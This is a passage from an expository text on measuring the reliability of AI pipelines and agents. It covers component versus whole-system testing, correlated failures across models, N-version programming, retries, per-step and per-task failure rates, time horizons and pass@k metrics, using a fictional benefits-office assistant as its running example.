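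Buyers of finished products usually cannot replace one part and hold the others fixed. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools as lawyers would use them. They wrote over 200 legal queries, registered them before the test and checked the outputs by hand. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement, so a correct statement of the law counted if the cited source did not support it. The figures are weak evidence about later versions of these products. Testing the whole product is still the right design for a law firm choosing between tools, since the firm will use the whole product. It is less helpful to the developer of the weaker tool, who cannot tell from the 42%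 whether to work on the search or on how the model interprets the results.

### What a tool-call score covers

When the assistant uses its calculator, it can go wrong at several points. The model might leave out a bracket, so the software cannot read the request. It might send a well-formed request for the wrong calculation, such as 210 × 0.5. A correct request might fail because the calculator is offline. Or the calculator might return 75, but the model might tell the claimant that her payment will fall *to* £75 instead of *by* £75. A score for "tool use" could cover any of these steps, and a failure at each one needs a different repair.

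The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well models call tools, scores some parts of the task separately. One track parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of code, and compares it with a specification. According to *APIGen* (2024), this checks that the call has the correct function name and data types and includes the required parameters. Another track runs the call and checks the outcome. A third tests whether the model detects that none of the available tools fits the request.

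One model can score very differently on these tracks. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of that period, scored 59% on syntax, 70% on execution and 46% on recognising unsuitable tools. The overall score of 59% does not show the low score on unsuitable tools, which matters most to an office whose claimants often ask about things the assistant has no tool for. The model also scored higher on execution than on syntax, so the tracks cannot be read as successive stages that the same calls pass through.

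The syntax check doesn't need a language model as a judge and gives the same result every time, which is why *Notation Matters* (2026) rates this leaderboard the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses. To keep the results reproducible, the evaluators left out the tasks that call live public services, whose responses change over time. Live services can also be slow or return errors, and a high score on the remaining tasks doesn't show how the model would respond when that happens.

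A check on format can also accept work with no correct content. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which an agent collects trade records through a tool and submits a cleaned set. The scorer checked the submission's format and whether it agreed with the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the true ones. An invented set of records and the correct set both scored 0.987 out of 1. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. The benefits office would have the same problem if it counted every well-formed calculator request as a success.

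### Failures between components

Some failures do not show up in any component's score, because every component did what its own test requires. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the software passed the model only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each retrieved document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contained it. Even if the retriever found all the right documents for these questions, a model that read perfectly would not find the answer in its context. Giving gpt-4.1 a tool to open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%.

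In a smaller case, Pagadala and colleagues used a scorer that accepted only answer lines beginning with "Exact answer:". In 23 runs, Nemotron bolded the line, which put asterisks at the start, and the scorer rejected it. The model's answer was readable, and the scorer had followed its rule. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, study such problems in users' reports of faults in agent software. These bugs appear only when the code handles a particular model response, so a developer will not find the explanation by inspecting the response or the code alone.

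Such failures can be classified by the connection where they start. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a taxonomy by Raj and colleagues (2026) that does this for 41 kinds of failure. The taxonomy also names the component whose owner should make the repair, which may not be where the error became visible. The best of four automated judges agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Jarmak notes that this supports the reproducibility of the labels but doesn't show that they identify the true cause.

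It can be hard to tell what caused a failure, even with a complete record. In one of Jarmak's examples, a planning agent chooses an obsolete interface, a coding agent implements the plan faithfully, and a checker reports that the result does not work. The planner seems to be at fault if it had access to the current documentation, but if the search index gave it an old copy, the fault occurred before the planning step. In another example, two agents start from the same version of a program and each makes a valid change, but the changes conflict when merged. The fault may lie in the order of merging or in the lack of a check for conflicts, and each agent would pass a test on its own.

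Automated tools for finding the cause of a failure are improving but still often wrong. Jarmak reports that, on one set of annotated failures from systems with several agents, an automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Ma and colleagues (2025) later reached 36.2% for the step. A developer could use such a method to decide which steps to examine first, but it is not accurate enough to settle the cause.

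### Repairing, choosing and retesting parts

Component tests locate a fault best when the evaluator changes one thing and runs the pipeline again. Suppose the assistant got 16 questions about starting a job wrong. The office reruns them with the governing passage in the context from the start, and the assistant now answers 12 correctly. The fault seems to lie in the search, which includes the model's query and the software's handling of the results as well as the retriever. But language models vary from run to run, and the assistant might have answered some of those 12 correctly on a second attempt without the passage. The office should therefore also rerun the 16 questions with an irrelevant passage of the same length. Pagadala and colleagues included this control and found that accuracy was higher with the decisive passage than with the irrelevant one, by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for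 Nemotron.

Component scores can help shortlist parts. Chen and colleagues tested five retrievers alone, which found between 1.2% and 14.5% of the evidence in their first five results. When the researchers paired each retriever with Qwen3-32B, accuracy followed the same order, as it did with another agent. Both agents made fewer than two searches per question, so their use of the retriever was probably closer to the isolated test than GPT-5's long runs were. BM25 later did well with short passages, which shows that a shortlist can leave out a good candidate if the test's documents and queries differ from the pipeline's. The office should therefore save queries from real runs of its assistant and test retrievers on those.

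Saved queries also help catch regressions, which are losses of performance after a change. If the office reorganises its handbook and recall on the saved queries drops from 95% to 80%, it has good reason to stop and investigate before any claimant is affected. An unchanged score is less informative. If the office replaces the model, the retriever will still score 95% on the saved queries, but the new model may write different queries, which that score doesn't cover.

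Improving one part of a system sometimes improves the final answers. When Meng and colleagues added a second model to reorder BM25's first 50 results, recall rose from 61.6% to 71.6% and accuracy from 57.2% to 68.9%. But in *NoteVQA* (2026), a test built on questions from online communities, adding search to a large model brought only a small net gain. Search corrected some answers but made others wrong that the model had got right without it.

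Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works, along with reports from practitioners, and concludes that improving one layer of a coding agent often fails to improve the outcome of the task. The review did not estimate how often this happens, and Jarmak graded the evidence without independent reviewers. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), who combined 27 papers on agent failures in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, raise the related concern that benchmark gains often obscure recurring failures. A supplier who raises a retriever's recall by five points has good reason to retest the whole pipeline, but cannot yet claim that users will get more right answers.

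## Can the reliability of a pipeline be calculated from its components?

The supplier could find out by retesting the whole pipeline. Calculating the answer from the scores of the parts would be quicker, as engineers do when they combine the failure rates of pumps and valves into a figure for a whole plant. The formulas are short, but the result depends on whether the parts tend to fail on the same questions, which component scores don't show.

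### Parts in series

Parts are in series if the process succeeds only when all of them do. Their failures are independent if a failure of one part doesn't change the chance that another fails on the same question. In that case the reliabilities multiply:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

In a fictional example, the benefits assistant's search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model reads the right passage correctly for 95%. The product of the two rates is 85.5%.

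Now suppose that 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that failures are independent within each group.

| Questions | Share | Search finds the passage | Model reads it correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% | 99% | 97.0% |
| Hard | 20% | 58% | 79% | 45.8% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 95% | 86.8% |

The averages for the two parts are the same as before, but the share of questions on which both succeed is now 86.8%. Out of 1,000 questions, the search fails on 100 and the model would misread the passage on 50. If these failures were independent, both would occur on 5 questions, and the pipeline would fail on 145. Here, both kinds of failure are more common on hard questions, so both occur on 18 questions and the pipeline fails on 132.

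The office can get the exact figure by scoring the model only on questions where the search succeeded. Those questions are easier on average, so the model answers 96.4% of them correctly, and 90% × 96.4% is 86.8%. This works whether or not the failures are independent. The 95% came from pasting the right passage into the context for every question, including the hard ones where the search would have failed. But to get the 96.4%, the office has to run the search and the model together, and then it can count the right answers without calculating anything from the components.

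The model also answers some questions correctly from memory when the search fails. If *s* is the search's success rate, *m* the model's success rate with the right passage and *u* its rate without it, then

*R* = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Suppose the model answers 50% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones correctly without any passage, or 44% on average. Putting the three averages into the formula gives 89.9%, but the true figure is 89.3%. The first term is too low by 1.3 points, as before. The second is too high by 1.9 points, because 84 of the 100 failed searches are on hard questions, which the model is also less likely to answer correctly without a passage. The two errors nearly cancel here, but with other numbers they might not.

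### Redundant parts

The model's memory acts as a backup for the search. Such parts are redundant, meaning that the process succeeds if at least one of them does. If their failures are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual probabilities of failure.

Suppose the office adds a second checker, and each checker misses 10% of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, 1% of wrong drafts will get past both. But if each misses 2% of wrong drafts in easy cases and 42% in hard ones, with the same 80–20 split, each still misses 10% overall and 3.6% get past both.

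Shared difficulty therefore raises the reliability of a series and lowers that of a redundant design. In a series, a second failure on the same question does no further harm, because the answer is already wrong. In a redundant design, only coinciding failures do harm. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove that for two parts the correction is the same in both cases:

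P(both succeed) = *r*₁*r*₂ + *c*
P(both fail) = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) + *c*

Here *c* is the covariance, which is positive when the parts tend to fail on the same questions. It is 1.3 points for the search and the model, and 2.6 points for the two checkers. In the series, the covariance raised the calculated reliability from 85.5% to 86.8%, a difference the office might never notice. For the checkers, it made joint misses more than three times as common.

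### Routes through the software

A pipeline sends different questions through different components. A fault in the calculator affects claimants who need a sum worked out, but not those who only want to know which form to fill in. *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) observed that a program with known errors can still give reliable service if users' requests don't reach the defective parts. The reliability of the service therefore depends on how often it uses each component and how reliable each one is.

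Engineers call models of this kind architecture-based. In Cheung's model, module *i* works correctly with probability *R*ᵢ and then passes control to module *j* with probability *P*ᵢⱼ. A failure in any module makes the whole run a failure. If *Q* is the matrix whose entries are *R*ᵢ*P*ᵢⱼ, and the run starts in module 1 and ends in module *n*, the reliability of the whole is

*R* = [(*I* − *Q*)⁻¹]₁ₙ × *R*ₙ

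The inverse matrix equals *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + …, so it adds up the successful routes of every length.

The reliability of a simple pipeline can be calculated without a matrix. Suppose an assistant's calculator step works 90% of the time, 40% of questions need it, and the other parts of the assistant work for 91% of questions. The assistant's reliability is then 0.91 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9), or 87.4%. If the share of questions that need the calculator rises to 80%, reliability falls to 83.7%, even though no component has changed.

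Failures can also occur when control passes between modules. Littlewood (1979), in *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure*, gave these transfers their own failure rates. An example of such a fault is a search agent receiving only the first few hundred words of each document.

Loops fit the model less well. Suppose a draft is sound 96% of the time and the software sends one in five sound drafts back to be rewritten. Cheung's formula gives a reliability of 95.0%, slightly below the 96% for a single draft, because each rewrite is another chance of a fatal failure. But the benefits assistant has a loop so that a bad draft doesn't have to be fatal. The formula also uses the same 96% for every draft, whatever happened earlier in the run.

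### Do separately written programs fail independently?

The redundancy formula suits hardware that wears out, since two copies of a valve seldom wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion doesn't follow immediately for software, whose failures come from design faults. Engineers nevertheless hoped to get the benefit of redundancy through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority output.

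Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Twenty-three versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed.

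The researchers then used each program's own failure rate to work out how often programs should fail together. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, and the failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on an input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

They calculated the chance of exactly one failure, *P*₁, in a similar way, so the chance of two or more is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that repeats the calculation, puts this at about 127 inputs in the million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed at once.

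The programmers worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also said that their result might not extend to other programs and didn't show N-version programming to be useless.

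Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected if failures had been independent. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. With independent failures, the groups would have averaged less than one failure.

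The two studies differ on the cause. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults they had examined came from ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their study to parts of their specification that are weak or especially hard. For an office that wants a second checker, the cause affects what would help. A third model might help if two checkers fail together because their different models have similar blind spots, but an unclear handbook causes the same problem for every checker that reads it.

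### Errors that language models share

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured shared failures directly in a chain of two agents. The agents worked on small retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code scored the results. When both agents used the same model, mistral-small-24b, the first failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the second on 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Multiplying the success rates also greatly underestimated the reliability of the agents in series, where both must succeed. It predicted that both would succeed on 38% of tasks, but they did so on 60%.

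In a chain, the second agent can fail because it received bad work from the first, so some of this overlap may not come from shared weaknesses. The researchers therefore also ran agents side by side, with no communication between them. Two copies of the same model still failed together on about 84% of the tasks that either of them failed. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association in every arrangement they tried, but using a model from a different company made no consistent further difference. The main experiment tested only one replacement from the same company and one from another, and the two also differed in ability. The result is therefore weak evidence for deciding whether to buy models from different companies.

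Other studies find shared errors across many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If that continues to hold, models will become less useful for catching each other's mistakes as they improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

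For some designs, it matters whether models give the same wrong answer. If two models give different wrong answers, the software can detect the disagreement and call a member of staff. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairings of runs by two models in which at least one is wrong, and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. It then compares that share with an expected value based partly on how often other models agree on a wrong answer to the same question. This helps to distinguish a similarity between the two models from a question that misleads nearly all models.

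Majority voting has both problems. If three models each have a reliability of *p* and fail independently, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 97.2% when *p* is 90%. If each is right on 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones, as in the example above, the majority is right on only 92.3% of questions overall.

Real votes show a similar shortfall. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they calculated for programs that fail independently. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the share was below 30%.

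A vote can also do worse than one of its members. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting does not identify which one. An office considering a vote should therefore compare it with the best model it could use alone, not the average member.

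### Retries and feedback loops

All these formulas treat a part's reliability as a fixed number. In the chain of two agents, the second agent's failure rate fell from 37.2% to 5.9% when the researchers put a much stronger model, grok-4.5, in the first position. The second agent used mistral-small-24b on tasks from the same source in both cases, but it failed less because far less of the work it received was bad.

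The second agent's failure rate isn't fixed even if we count only the tasks on which the first agent succeeded. It was 1.4% when the first agent used the weaker model and 4.3% when it used the stronger one. The weaker model had probably failed on most of the hard tasks, so the ones it completed were easy. Replacing one part of a pipeline can therefore change the conditional reliability of the next part, even if that part stays the same.

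In a loop, a part's output affects its own later input. Retries are the simplest case. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts, and the software notices every failure, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Two attempts at 90% would give 99%. But a retry faces the same question, so it is exactly as difficult as the first attempt. If the 90% is an average of 98% on easy questions and 58% on hard ones, two attempts give 96.4%.

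The software also has to detect the failure, and its checker makes mistakes. Suppose a draft is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. In the first round, the checker then accepts right answers to 76% of questions and wrong answers to 2%, and the other 22% get another draft. If every new draft had the same 80% chance of being right, the loop would end with 97.4% right answers and 2.6% wrong ones. More retries would hardly change this, because the checker has already accepted almost all the remaining wrong answers.

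Later drafts are unlikely to have the same 80% chance of being right. The questions that need another draft are harder on average, and the context now contains a rejected draft and an objection. The objection may help, but the earlier draft may do harm, as Pagadala and colleagues found with Nemotron. If later drafts are right only 40% of the time, then with a limit of five drafts the assistant answers 93.1% of questions correctly and 4.7% incorrectly, and refers the remaining 2.2% to staff. The share of wrong answers nearly doubles, although the first draft and the checker have the same scores as before.

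The office can still calculate the loop's reliability if it measures each round separately. It can use its logs to find how often a second draft is right after the first was rejected, and how often the checker accepts that second draft. Those figures apply only to this loop. If the office rewrites the checker's instructions, the checker will reject different drafts and raise different objections, so the share of second drafts that are right may change too.

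Retries can make the components they call less reliable. Jarmak notes that unlimited retries put extra load on a service when it has the least capacity to spare. A calculator that answers 99% of requests on a normal day may answer far fewer when thousands of runs are retrying at once. Pan and colleagues list runaway retries as a failure of the loop, which can happen even when each output looks plausible.

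### An estimate, a bound or neither

A calculation gives a fair estimate if the parts' scores come from the kinds of input that the pipeline will send them, and if it accounts for shared failures. One way to account for these is to divide the questions into groups of similar difficulty, multiply the parts' scores within each group, and average the results over the expected mix of questions. The office also has to know which parts each question uses and how often the rule that combines their outputs fails.

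Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, carried out such a calculation for three models that read web pages and voted on the hazard warnings for chemical substances. They scored each model separately on substances with one warning and with several, and assumed a 20–80 mix of the two. If *V* is the chance that the voting software fails and *F* is the chance that at least two models fail, the system fails with probability

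*V* + (1 − *V*) × *F*

Adding more models can't push the system's failure rate below *V*. The study assumed that *V* was 0.1% and calculated that the system would fail between 3.6% and 6.2% of the time. The actual votes gave a range of 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but the study had only nine substances and both ranges came from the same runs, so it didn't test a prediction. The vote was not clearly better than the best model alone, whose range was 0.05% to 3.6%. The only wrong vote occurred when one model's call was lost and the software fell back on two voters, a rule the calculation had left out.

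When an evaluator has only the average scores, a bound is safer than an estimate. If a search succeeds on 90% of questions and a model on 95%, both succeed on at least 85% (if their failures never coincide) and at most 90% (if the model fails only on questions that the search also fails). These bounds don't assume independence. If the evaluator knows that failures tend to coincide, the lower bound rises to the product, 85.5%. For the two checkers, the same knowledge makes the 1% figure the best case and 10% the worst.

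These bounds soon become too wide to use. For four parts in series at 75% each, the pipeline's reliability could be anything from zero to 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often parts succeed together. In their data on four agents, all four succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The success rates of single agents and pairs placed that figure between 50.8% and 55.7%, and adding the rates for groups of three narrowed it to between 52.7% and 53.4%. After allowing for chance in the sample, they could guarantee a lower limit of only 41.2%. An evaluator who can run all four agents on the same tasks can also count the successes directly, so the method is most useful when nobody has run the complete pipeline.

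Some calculations give neither an estimate nor a bound. For example, multiplying a retriever's score on one set of questions by a model's score on another produces a number that doesn't describe performance on any set of questions. Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence can also fail, and that failure is harder to notice. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two cases in which three parts had the same individual success rates and the same rates for each pair. All three parts succeeded together 39.2% of the time in one case and 33.0% in the other, but the fitted model gave the higher figure for both. In simulations of the second case, a lower limit that should have held 95% of the time held only 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data made the wrong estimate more precise.

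If the parts almost never fail, testing can't establish the independence that such a calculation assumes. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion runs, and no test is long enough to check that. The office's checkers fail often enough to be tested in an afternoon. On 1,000 wrong drafts, both checkers would miss about 10 if their failures were independent, and about 36 with the shared difficulty in the example. Running both on the same drafts would show which figure is closer.

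## Should failures be counted per step, per task or per deployment?

If the benefits office knows how many steps, questions and sessions its assistant has handled, it can convert wrong answers per step into wrong answers per question or per session. It also needs to know how the failures are spread over steps, tasks and runs before it can predict how often a long task will finish without an error, or whether a year will pass without one.

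### From a step to a task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps if it succeeds at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step lets it complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

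Both calculations assume that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that a single error makes the whole task fail. If either assumption is wrong, the true figure may be well above or below 37%. Each agent in this table could score 99% per step on some test.

| How the agent performs | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% at every step, and any error is fatal | 37% |
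| 99% at every step, but the agent repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |
| 100% per step on half the tasks, 98% per step on the other half | 57% |
| 99% per step for the first 50 steps, 97% after that | 13% |

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

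Accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on, partly because the context grew longer. Errors in the record of earlier turns also contributed. Putting more wrong totals into that record made the models less accurate on turn 100. Larger models handled long contexts better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Those errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new agent's error rate will rise during a task, or that it won't.

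A model can also score high on the study's measure of *step accuracy* and still fail the task. The measure counts a step as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model that makes one mistake on turn 3 and adds correctly on the other 99 turns scores 99% per step, but its final total is wrong.

Software can sometimes correct errors before they add up. Moving a tower of 20 disks in the puzzle Towers of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of making them all. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the puzzle with a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call to the model covered a single move, and the prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks. The software discarded answers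 that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a sampled answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)³)

With *p* at 99.9%, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, and the whole puzzle has a 99.9% chance of success. This assumes that the samples fail independently, but components and repeated model calls often don't. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. Still, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting, so some positions were much harder than others.

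The experiment measured how reliably a system can carry out a strategy it has been given, on a task that divides into small steps with one right answer each. Few office tasks are like this. Sinha and colleagues ran preliminary tests in which a model handled many steps in one answer, and majority voting only marginally increased the number of steps it could handle. One possible reason is that too few of the sampled answers get every step right for the vote to select a correct one.

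Tasks outside such experiments have no standard step. Suppose an evaluator counts a search as one step and finds that 99% of searches succeed. If she counts querying and reading the results as two steps, the success rate rises to about 99.5% per step, although the agent is the same. A per-step rate is of little use unless the report defines a step and gives the number of steps in a typical task.

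### Failures per minute of human work

Evaluators can avoid defining a step by measuring a task by how long it takes a person. The research organisation METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It estimated each agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need. It then has a half-life *T*, like a radioactive substance, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

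*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model predicts that an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's data at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, compared with the 19 minutes Ord's model predicts at 80%. Across AI models, METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR had too little data to measure horizons at rates such as 95% with confidence.

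Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

Here *λ* sets the time scale, and the failure rate falls during a task if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. The data therefore provide very little evidence about how long a task can be if it must succeed 99% of the time.

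*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that these curves can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It completes 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 30% of two-hour tasks (55% squared). The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks at either length, so its successes on two-hour tasks are mostly on easy ones.

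Running each task twice can help separate the two explanations. In this example, the agent succeeds both times on 38% of one-hour tasks, which equals its success rate on two-hour tasks. If its failure rate rose during a task, it would complete fewer than 38% of the two-hour tasks, and if the rate fell, it would complete more. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the runs pointed to a rising rate. In the newer dataset, that result disappeared when Zhao excluded tasks for which METR had estimated human completion times instead of measuring them.

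The method assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty and that runs of the same task are independent. Even if both assumptions hold, an apparent rise could mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can handle two-hour tasks should test it on two-hour tasks, because neither curve extrapolates reliably from shorter ones.

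### Several runs of the same task

Evaluators who run each task *k* times usually report one of two figures. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If runs of a task are independent and task *i* has success rate *p*ᵢ, then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ
pass^k = the average over tasks of *p*ᵢᵏ

Three agents with the same average can have very different results over eight runs.

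| Success rates on the tasks | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Half the tasks at 100%, half at 60% | 80% | over 99.9% | 51% |
| Four tasks in five at 100%, the rest at 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Calculating pass^8 therefore requires knowing how the successes are spread over the tasks, not just their average. In METR's data they are spread unevenly. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that requiring four successes in four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. With Ord's constant failure rate, it would shorten by a factor of four.

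pass@k is useful when somebody can recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask for eight programs and keep one that passes. A claimant who received eight different answers would not know which to believe. pass^k suits an office that wants everyone with the same question to get the right answer. But eight claimants usually bring eight different questions. If these are a random sample, the chance that all eight get right answers is 17% for every agent in the table, because only the average matters.

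Raising an agent's observed success rate on a task to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average for *k* > 1. Suppose an agent succeeds in four out of five runs. Squaring 80% gives 64% for pass^2. The five runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the unbiased estimate is 60%. With *c* successes in *n* runs, the general formula is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula requires at least *k* runs, so five runs can't provide an unbiased estimate of pass^8.

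### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task to measure more than success. Their measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency of path | 1 minus the average difference between two runs, in their mix of actions and in the order of those actions |
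| Consistency of resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for quantities such as cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher stated confidence |
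| Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made some tool calls fail, changed the format of tools and data, and rephrased the instructions. If the benefits assistant answered 91% of the original questions correctly and 82% of the rephrased ones, its robustness to rephrasing would be 82/91, or 0.90. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. They leave safety out of this average so that good scores elsewhere cannot obscure a rare but severe violation.

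They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. They used the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Those 26 were the airline tasks that remained after earlier researchers had found errors in the others. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

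The detailed results are more useful than the overall score. Outcomes varied between runs even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many became less accurate when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better. On GAIA, however, confidence did not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and an office would need that ability to refer doubtful answers to staff.

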